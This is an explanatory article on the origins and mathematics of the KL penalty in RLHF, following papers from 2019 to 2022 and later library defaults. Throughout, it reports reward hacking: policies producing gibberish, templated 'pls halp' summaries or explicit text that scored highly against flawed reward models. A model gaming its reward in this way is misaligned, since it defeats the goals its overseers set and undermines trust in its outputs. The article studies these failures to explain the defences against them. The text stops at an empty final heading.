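# The origins of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2019 to 2022

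## What the KL penalty is and where the idea came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare samples of the model's output, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on those predictions. The KL penalty lowers that score as the model moves away from the model it started as. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The idea is older than its use on large language models. OpenAI researchers combined this training method with the penalty in 2019 and developed the combination in a 2020 paper on summarization and a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement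 Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Policy, reward model and PPO

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a large body of text. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of a whole output y given a prompt x. In reinforcement learning terms, this distribution is a policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Algorithms built for games and robots can therefore also train a language model, if there is a reward.

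There is no formula for a good summary, and people cannot score every sample. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used two million samples in a training run but had at most 60,000 human labels. Researchers can instead learn the reward from a limited number of human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. They then fitted a network r to these choices, with the probability that someone prefers clip 1 given by e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text and asked labelers to pick the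 best of four outputs. A network like this, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, is called a reward model.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that then raises the score, comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). In each round, the current policy generates a batch of samples, and the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. Several passes of gradient ascent over the batch then make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Reusing a batch saves data, but each pass moves the policy further from the one that produced the samples. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. This technique,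 called clipping, averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, largely because training went badly wrong on one task.

PPO optimizes whatever reward it is given, but a learned reward is reliable only near the samples that people compared. If labelers have only seen fluent sentences, their answers don't determine the score of a string of repeated exclamation marks. The reward model still scores it, and if the score happens to be high, PPO makes such strings more likely. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a distributional shift between the samples the reward model was trained on and the samples it later scores. Christiano and colleagues ran into it in the video game Pong when they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid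 losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

### The divergence and the log-ratio of one output

One remedy is to charge the policy for leaving the region where the reward model can be trusted. If π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, then for a given prompt

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

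The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The sum runs over every possible output, and nobody can compute it directly: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a continuation of 24 tokens has more than 10¹¹² possible forms. But the sum is also an average over outputs that the policy itself generates. It is therefore enough to sample one output and take its log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), as an estimate. Because the probability of an output is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio splits into a sum:

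log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it.

Suppose an output has two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.4. Each token is twice as likely under the policy, so each contributes log 2, or 0.693 nats, and the output's log-ratio is 1.39 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.139 from the reward. If an output is more likely under the reference than under the policy, its log-ratio is negative and the penalty adds to the reward. The average log-ratio over the policy's outputs is never negative.

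The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. As Lambert explains, this direction gives a large penalty where the policy puts substantial probability on text that is improbable under the reference. The penalty for dropping text that the reference would produce is small by comparison. A policy that drops outputs holding half of the reference's probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A policy that always produces one output with a reference probability of one in a million has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

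### Two limits that are easy to confuse

PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both keep the policy being trained close to another policy. Clipping compares it with the policy from the previous round, while the KL penalty compares it with a reference that stays fixed throughout training. With clipping alone, thousands of small steps in the same direction can still move the policy very far from where it began. The KL penalty discourages that total drift, but without clipping, a single update can still be destructively large.

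The confusion is understandable, because the PPO paper has its own KL penalty, with a coefficient named β and a rule for adapting it. After each update, Schulman and colleagues doubled β if the measured divergence from the previous policy exceeded 1.5 times a target, and halved it if the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. The best setting of this variant scored 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. Both methods limit how far the policy moves in each update. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that a KL penalty between successive policies reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly if its coefficient can vary from sample to sample.

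In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain that clipping keeps updates stable, while the reference penalty counters reward hacking, where poor outputs receive high scores. They argue that the two limits come into conflict during training because the policy has to stay close to two models that are drifting apart. When they replaced both limits with a weighted sum of two KL penalties, a language model judge preferred the result to that of standard PPO in 58.5% of comparisons on a helpfulness task. That margin is modest and comes from an automated judge, but the conflict itself follows from the growing distance between the two models.

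### KL control, from steering systems to melodies

The penalty toward a fixed reference comes from stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering systems that behave partly at random. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) treats a class of problems that it traces to work by Emanuel Todorov in 2007. In these problems, a system has free dynamics q, its distribution over paths when nobody intervenes. A controller replaces q with a distribution p, chosen to minimize the expected cost of the states visited plus KL(p‖q). The best p has a closed form, which is q with each path's probability multiplied by e^(−cost) and the total rescaled to one, so high-cost paths become rarer and paths of equal cost keep their relative probabilities.

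The same algebra holds for a language model. With a reward r and a penalty coefficient β, the best policy is the reference distribution with each output reweighted by e^(r/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also observe that maximizing reward without a penalty must lead to what they call distribution collapse, in which the model degenerates and loses its variety. They see the penalty as part of the goal itself, not only as a way to compensate for a faulty reward.

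Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought KL control to networks that generate sequences. Earlier researchers had pretrained such networks on data and then let reinforcement learning overwrite what the networks had learned. Jaques and colleagues thought this unwise where the reward is incomplete or imperfect, as hand-written rewards usually are. They maximized

L(q) = E_q[r(τ)]/c − KL(q‖p),

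where τ is a whole sequence, q the policy in training and p a frozen copy of the pretrained network. Multiplying through by c gives E_q[r(τ)] − c·KL(q‖p), so c has the role that β has in RLHF.

In their main experiment, they trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs and then rewarded it for following rules from a composition textbook: stay in key, resolve leaps, repeat motifs, and avoid repeating one note too often. In the original network's melodies, 63.3% of notes fell in excessively repeated segments. After training with any of three variants of the method, the figure was 0.03% or less. The three variants also stayed closer to the data than a fourth network, which was trained on the rules alone, with no prior. The fourth network's melodies had an average probability of about 0.026 per note under the original network, which is what random choice among the 38 available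 actions would give.

Listeners then gave 192 ratings of pairs of melodies, and they rated all three variants significantly above the original network (p < .001). They heard no melodies from the network trained on rules alone, so the ratings show that reinforcement learning with a prior improved on the original network, but not whether the prior contributed to the improvement. The evidence for the prior itself is the probability measurement, which uses the prior as its standard. A second experiment, on generating molecules, gave an early example of reward hacking. The model could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the simple molecule "N" (ammonia, in the notation used) or long chains of carbon, so the researchers added more hand-written penalties to stop it.

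### Dialogue, and rewards from people's reactions

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, made the comparison missing from the music study two years earlier. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user input and reply. They computed rewards from people's reactions: positive sentiment, conversation length, number of words typed, and laughter (a count of "ha"). They also added a reward for asking questions. They then trained new bots on this fixed batch, without letting them try out sentences during training.

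Learning from a fixed batch makes errors in the reward estimates worse. The bots used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible next word and favors the word with the highest estimate. The estimates are noisy for words that the batch hardly covers, so favoring the highest estimate favors overestimates. A KL penalty toward a pretrained dialogue model steers the bots back to realistic words, whose estimates are supported by data.

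Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the bots and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The bots with KL control had significantly higher total scores than those without it (F = 4.781, p < .05), although the confidence intervals of individual bots overlap. Plain Q-learning (Batch Q) collected reward easily by asking a question every turn and filling each reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The bots with KL control wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite.

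According to a footnote, users reacted better to these bots than to the pretrained model, but did not rate their quality any higher. The published successor, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), by Jaques, Shen and colleagues, reports the full comparison, with a larger batch of conversations and 80 new raters. The totals below are sums of the five scales, so the maximum is 35.

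| Bot | 2019 total | 2020 total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | not listed | 16.03 |
| Batch Q, no KL control | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (picks among words sampled from the pretrained model) | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| KL control with Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL control with Ψ-learning (a softer maximum) | 14.67 | 11.30 |

KL control again beat the alternatives (F = 7.328, p < .005), but the original model, without reinforcement learning, beat them all by a margin well outside the confidence intervals. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small batch made the trained bots repetitive, and they concede that their rewards did not capture what makes a good conversation. The penalty limited the damage from these poor rewards but did not improve the rewards themselves.

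### Learning from preferences without a model to stay near

The other source of RLHF, the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots, used a reward model trained on human comparisons but no penalty toward a fixed reference. Christiano and colleagues started from randomly initialized policies, so such a penalty would have kept the agent close to random actions. For the robots, they used an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, but not how far it moves from the starting policy over many updates. To address errors in the learned reward, they had people compare new clips throughout training, so that the reward model was updated as the agent's behavior changed.

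A pretrained language model's starting distribution already contains grammar, facts and style that are worth keeping. Ziegler and colleagues say they follow the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and colleagues in using a KL constraint to stop the model from drifting too far from that distribution. Those earlier papers had applied the constraint to fairly small recurrent networks, with rewards based on hand-written rules or formulas for people's reactions. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were the first to use it with a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a reward model trained on human comparisons.

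## Ziegler et al. (2019): the penalty and its adaptive coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model wrote a 24-token continuation of a book excerpt, and labelers chose the continuation that was most "positive and happy" or most "vividly descriptive". In the two summarization tasks, it summarized a CNN or Daily Mail article, or a Reddit post, in up to 75 tokens. Each PPO run used two million samples, in batches of 1,024 for style and 512 for summarization.

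The reference policy, which they write ρ, was GPT-2 itself for summarization and GPT-2 with further training on books for the style tasks. In both cases they lowered its sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier. PPO then maximized a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Ziegler et al. rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this scaling and β = 0.1, an output that scores one standard deviation higher can have a log-ratio 10 nats larger before the penalty cancels the gain.

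According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the style tasks from OpenAI's released code, PPO receives the penalty token by token and the reward model's score only at the last token. For example, if an output has three tokens with log-ratios of −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64, a score of 0.4, and β = 0.15, the rewards for the three tokens are about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. They add up to 0.36, the same total the formula gives for the whole output, but the separate rewards let PPO attribute each departure from the reference to the token where it occurs.

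### Three reasons for the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy within the range where r is valid, and, in the style tasks, is part of the task definition.

Entropy measures how random a distribution is. For a policy, it is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own outputs. Splitting the log-ratio shows where the bonus comes from:

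−β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = −β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x).

On average, the term with π equals β times the policy's entropy, so it rewards variety. The term with ρ rewards text that is probable under the reference.

The style tasks suggest that the penalty kept the distributional shift described earlier small enough for the reward model to remain valid. Labelers preferred the trained model to the reference model in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness, even though training used only 5,000 labels, all on samples from the reference model. Collecting labels throughout training, on the policy's latest samples, made almost no difference, with comparisons between the two versions splitting 50–50 for sentiment and 52–48 for descriptiveness. Fresh labels seemed to help in summarization, where labelers preferred the model trained with them in 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts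 and 65% for news. Ziegler and colleagues caution that results varied considerably between training runs.

The KL term helped define the style tasks because labelers were told to judge only mood or physical detail, not whether a continuation made sense or followed from the excerpt. A labeler could correctly choose a cheerful non sequitur, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to encourage coherence and topicality. The summarization instructions did call for accurate summaries that made sense on their own, so the reward model could learn some of these qualities from the labels.

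### Training with no penalty

Ziegler and colleagues built a mock sentiment task to study the method without the noise of human judgment. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log odds, log [p/(1 − p)], as the reward, where p is the predicted probability that a text is positive. They then ran PPO on this reward with β set to zero.

The policy reached an average score of about +8.0, which means the classifier rated its text 99.97% positive, but the text was gibberish. The published samples cover three excerpts, about a woman in love, a quarrel over a dress, and a man who may have missed a doomed flight. The policy wrote the same string for all three, which begins "! These These These sound flowed instantly" and then repeats "easily" several times.

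Adding an entropy bonus did not help. Ziegler and colleagues set its target to 30 nats, the entropy of a uniform choice among about ten trillion (e³⁰) outputs. The average score was again about +8.0, and the samples just rearranged a few words and phrases, such as "instantly", "Liam" and "Love this ride".

Splitting the log-ratio into its π and ρ terms shows why randomness alone does not preserve language. An entropy bonus keeps only the π term, so it depends on how widely the policy spreads its probability, not on which outputs receive it. It is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference that gives every string of tokens the same probability, and almost all such strings are gibberish. An entropy target of 30 nats over 24 tokens averages 1.25 nats per token, or about 3.5 equally likely choices at each position, which a policy can reach by choosing at random among high-scoring adverbs.

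The evidence is only six samples from each policy, with no human ratings, but these are enough to make the failure clear. They do not show how small β can be before text breaks down, because the failure occurred with no penalty at all. The classifier's score was by definition the goal of this task, and PPO achieved that goal, which did not include coherence. The failure therefore differs from the usual case, in which the reward model is flawed.

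### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy for a given β is the reweighted reference distribution introduced earlier:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, derives this in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r = β log(π_opt/ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the modified reward and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

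average R = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_opt).

Training cannot change Z, so the average is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, and that happens only when π equals π_opt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, A and B. The reference gives A a probability of 0.99 and B a probability of 0.01, and the reward is 1 for A and 8 for B. The odds of B against A are then (0.01/0.99) · e^(7/β).

| β | Probability of B | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
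|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.01 | 1.07 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 7.42 | 3.94 |

β = 1 is the best of these settings if B is a rare but excellent answer, and the worst if B is nonsense that the reward model overrates. The formula treats deserved and mistaken rewards the same way. It also doesn't rule out any output, since a language model gives every string some probability, however small. An output that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than A under the reference becomes as likely as A once its reward is 100β higher than A's. That is 10 standard deviations of reward at β = 0.1 and one at β = 0.01.

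PPO may also fall short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap on the mock sentiment task with a smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters. They estimated the optimal reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by e^(r/β), then plotted reward against KL for this optimum and for policies trained with PPO. After two million samples, the number used in their main experiments, the policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. Reward kept rising at larger divergences, where they could not estimate the optimum because the number of samples the estimate needs grows roughly as e^KL, from about 22,000 at 10 nats to nearly 500 million at 20. They write in the caption that the extra reward comes with less natural samples, although the plot does not measure naturalness.

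Korbak and Perez's Bayesian reading of this formula separates the modeling problem of choosing a target distribution from the inference problem of getting a network to match it. The gibberish produced without a penalty is a modeling failure, because the target was wrong. The gap that remains after two million samples is an inference failure, and more training can narrow it.

Korbak and Perez would keep the penalty even with a perfect reward, but they grant that the case for it is less obvious in translation or summarization, where a user may need just one good output. They reply that a full distribution still carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. They also concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. Nor does it explain the observation by Bai and colleagues in 2022 that reward rises roughly with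 the square root of the KL during RLHF.

### Adjusting β during training

With a fixed β, the final KL is an outcome of training, and Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to predict. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Because reward tends to rise with KL, one method could then look better than another just because its policy had moved further. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary, using what they call a log-space proportional controller:

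e_t = clip( [KL(π_t‖ρ) − KL_target] / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + K · e_t), with K = 0.1.

The error e_t is the KL's relative distance from the target, clipped to between -0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 12, the relative error of 1 is clipped to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates, and a style run has nearly 2,000. At a KL of 6.6 the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Below the target, β falls. These small steps keep one unusual batch from changing β much, but they also make the controller slow to respond, so the KL can exceed the target. When Hugging Face's researchers trained a larger GPT-2 with optimizer settings that made early updates too aggressive, the KL in one sentiment run reached 17.5 nats, against a target of 6.

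Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 nats for descriptiveness, 10 for sentiment, and 8 for learning curves on the mock task. Over 24 tokens, 6 nats is 0.25 nats per token, so the policy typically makes its chosen tokens about 1.3 times as likely as the reference model does. For summarization, they kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

In place of the paper's constant K, the released code multiplies the clipped error by the number of samples in the batch and divides by a "horizon" of 10,000. With batches of 1,024 this gives 0.102, which matches the published K, while batches of 512 would halve the speed of adjustment. The code starts β at 0.15 and, as Hugging Face reports, sets the target to 6 for both style tasks, although the paper gives 10 for sentiment. The Hugging Face post also describes the controlled quantity as the divergence from the previous policy,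 but in the paper's formula it is the divergence from the fixed reference.

The adaptive penalty in the 2017 PPO paper controls divergence from the previous policy. Schulman and colleagues tested targets between 0.003 and 0.03 nats for a single update, whereas a target of 6 nats applies to the total drift since the start of training. The 2017 rule can double or halve β in one step because the divergence it measures starts from zero at each update. Total drift builds up over many updates, so corrections to β of at most 2% can keep pace with it.

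### What became of the controller

Other developers adopted both the controller and its parameter values. In version 0.11.0 of TRL, a widely used library for training language models, Hugging Face's PPO Trainer turned adaptive control on by default, with a starting β of 0.2, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. The target of 6 nats was chosen for continuations of 24 tokens, where it allows 0.25 nats per token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, it allows 0.006 nats per token, about a fortieth as much.

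By 2026 the default had changed. Hugging Face's current *PPO Trainer* lists the method as experimental and has a single fixed coefficient of 0.05. Another open-source library, verl, offers both a fixed and an adaptive coefficient, starting at 0.001, but leaves the penalty out of the reward unless the user switches it on, according to its 2025 documentation, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*. PyTorch still provides the controller in its reinforcement learning library and cites the 2019 paper for it. Thinking Machines, which runs a training service, sets the coefficient to zero by default and suggests 0.05 as a moderate starting point. Lambert describes a general return to a small, constant β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models.

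The controller helped researchers compare runs at equal distance from the reference, which matters less when training a single model for use. A fixed β directly sets how much additional reward is needed to offset each nat of divergence. It also keeps the optimum π_opt the same throughout training, whereas a controller moves the optimum whenever it changes β.

### Fluent text with the wrong content

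The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reference would plausibly write, whether or not the reward favors the right text. In summarization, the models trained with 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The penalty did little to prevent this because copied sentences are fluent and GPT-2 already copied some of the time before training. Labelers preferred the copies to summaries written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. In OpenAI's accompanying post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers disagree with their labelers and call the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspect that labelers in a hurry looked for copying because it is quick to check.

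A programming error gave a starker example. While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole modified reward would have turned the penalty into a bonus for leaving the reference, and the result would have been incoherent text. But the bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well. For the penalty, the two reversals canceled out, so PPO in effect maximized

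−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The optimum of this objective is ρ · e^(−r/β), the reference distribution reweighted toward the text that people rate worst. The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only explicit continuations, even when the excerpt was innocent, and it wrote them in natural language. OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The penalty had worked as intended, because it keeps the text fluent regardless of whether the content is good.

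The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop the production line, would have allowed any labeler to stop the run.

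## Stiennon et al. (2020): varying the penalty in summarization

The 2019 summarization models copied from their sources because hurried labelers rewarded copying, and changing the penalty could not have corrected the labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit posts with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and more careful labeling. They trained the labelers and kept checking their work. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, and ran PPO again, rather than collecting labels while PPO was running. On a shared set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

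### A supervised model as the reference

In 2019 the reference for summarization was plain GPT-2. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their pretrained models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and used the resulting SFT model as both the starting point and the reference:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x)].

The formula has the same form as before, but staying close to the reference now means staying close to human-style summaries. The supervised models also copied less than pretrained models prompted with examples. About 49% of the word pairs in their summaries came from the post, compared with 61% to 76% for the pretrained models. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 53% for the smaller model and 46% for the larger one.

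The paper gives the KL term two purposes. As an entropy bonus, it encourages exploration and deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", or always writing the same kind of output. It also keeps outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on. The paper does not repeat the third reason given in 2019, that the penalty is part of the task definition. This omission fits the task, in which labelers judged whether a summary was clear, accurate and faithful to the post.

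Both main runs used a fixed β of 0.05. Differences between the reward model's scores are log odds, so a summary that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. At β = 0.05, one point of reward offsets the penalty for 20 nats of divergence. An appendix lists the divergence that several policies reached, and multiplying each value by β gives that policy's average penalty.

| Reward model | Policy size | β | KL from the reference (nats) | Average penalty |
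|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.3B | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| Third version | 1.3B | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Third version | 1.3B | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| Third version | 1.3B | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| Final version | 1.3B | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.90 |
| Final version | 6.7B | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.70 |

Halving β multiplied the divergence by five when policies were trained against the third reward model. The final policies still wrote good summaries at divergences of 14 and 18 nats. Labelers preferred the 1.3B model's summaries to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

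How far a policy can safely move depends on the reward model's training data. The final reward model's data included more than 8,000 comparisons of summaries from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The third reward model had not been trained on summaries from policies that far away, so the same β was safer with the final model.

### Quality rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against the third version of their reward model at a range of β to find out how far they could optimize against it before its scores became useless. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As β fell and the policies moved further from the initial policy, labelers liked the summaries less and less, while the reward model predicted higher and higher preference for them. Eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with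 human preference, an effect known as reward model overoptimization.

The curve shows that β can be too small as well as too large. Because β and distance changed together, the curve can't show whether the penalty does anything beyond limiting distance. The experiment didn't include a policy trained with no penalty and stopped at the same distance, which might have been just as good.

### The "KL 250" samples

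One policy in this experiment ended 250 nats from the reference. For a 48-token summary, the longest the task allowed, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so the tokens the policy sampled were typically about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the reference.

An appendix includes eight of its summaries, which share a template. All eight contain some form of the word "thoghtwise" and three question marks followed by "negatively effecting". Four use "postponees", and five end with "pls halp". One summarizes a post about a broken refrigerator as a complaint that the "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", with a request to change this "dumbass" behavior.

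Stiennon and colleagues say that the summaries are low in quality but still reflect the rough gist of the posts. That is true of the refrigerator summary but too favorable to some of the others. One human-written summary describes a girlfriend who is secretive about her own social media use, while the policy's summary of the same post says she snoops through someone else's things.

The pleas for help may come from a flaw in the reward model. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time. The reward models were also biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only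 63% of the time. These tests used later reward models than the one behind the eight samples, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

These samples probably came from a model trained with a weak KL penalty, though they are commonly presented as what happens without one. The paper describes the experiment as a range of penalty coefficients and reports no run at β = 0, but it never states the coefficient of the KL 250 model. The well-known run with no penalty is from 2019, in which GPT-2 wrote the same string of gibberish for every excerpt.

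The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that even a weak penalty preserves some meaning. The 2019 reward was a sentiment classifier, and a policy could score well on it with text unrelated to the excerpt. The 2020 reward model took both the post and the summary as input, so the reward alone encouraged the policy to stay on topic.

### The same reward at a shorter distance

Best-of-N sampling optimizes a reward without any training: draw n outputs from the reference, score them all, and keep the best. Its divergence has an exact formula if no two outputs have the same score. Let u be the share of the reference's probability that lies on outputs scoring lower than a given one. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples its density is n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. The KL divergence is the average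 logarithm of this ratio. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n,

KL = log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.2 for n = 512 and 6.6 for n = 2,048, the largest value Stiennon and colleagues tried. Unlike PPO, best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, so the log-ratio of any single output is at most 7.6 nats for n = 2,048.

At equal average reward, labelers judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, though the paper does not include the data. The PPO policies had moved further from the reference policy to reach that reward. The same KL divergence from the reference can therefore accompany very different amounts of improvement or damage.

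*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), confirms this with measurements. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to improve the outputs, and also far more to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against the score being optimized instead of against KL. They point out that a policy can change in ways that raise the KL without affecting the true reward or the optimized score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. A KL distance that is safe for one algorithm therefore can't be assumed to be safe for another.

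### Penalty or early stopping

Gao and colleagues also ran the comparison that the 2020 experiment lacked. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, 10% of which they held out for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

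With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score during reinforcement learning followed

R = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b). In terms of KL, a policy has lost everything it gained once it has gone about 7.4 times (e²) as far as the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. These runs had no KL penalty. Starting from a supervised model, they improved before they got worse, so training without a penalty does not ruin a policy at once.

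In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They liken the effect to early stopping, which means ending training before quality declines.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance, as one would expect from the closed-form optimum from 2019, which has the highest possible proxy reward for its KL. The gold score did not rise with it, so the gap between apparent and true quality grew, and they left the penalty out of all their other runs.

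If the result holds generally, setting the penalty amounts to choosing a stopping point, and a developer needs human evaluations to find the right β just as they would to decide when to stop. But the result comes from one pair of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping also slowed the drift in every run, including those with no penalty. A gold model made from the same kind of network as its proxies may also share errors with them that people would not make.

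### A wrong reward stays wrong

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object to the penalty on principle in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that keeping a policy near its reference limits how hard it optimizes a flawed reward without correcting the reward, and also suppresses improvements far from the reference. They would rather change the reward itself to account for the ways it might be wrong. Their method considers a set of plausible rewards around the learned one and looks for a policy that would not fall far short of the best policy under any of them.

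Yet their own mathematics supplies an argument for limiting KL. Let h(y) be the size of the reward model's error on an output y. For any positive number λ,

average of h under π ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π‖π_ref) + log (average of e^(λh) under π_ref)].

The last term depends only on the reference, so the bound on the error grows linearly with the KL. Suppose a reward model is wrong by 10 points on outputs that the reference produces once in a million samples, and is right on everything else. With λ = 1.38, the average error of a policy at 1 nat is at most 1.2 points. At 14 nats the bound exceeds 10, so it no longer rules out a policy that produces only these outputs. Wang and colleagues likewise use the KL to measure how much to distrust the reward, and do not add it to the objective as a penalty.

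### When the penalty earns its cost

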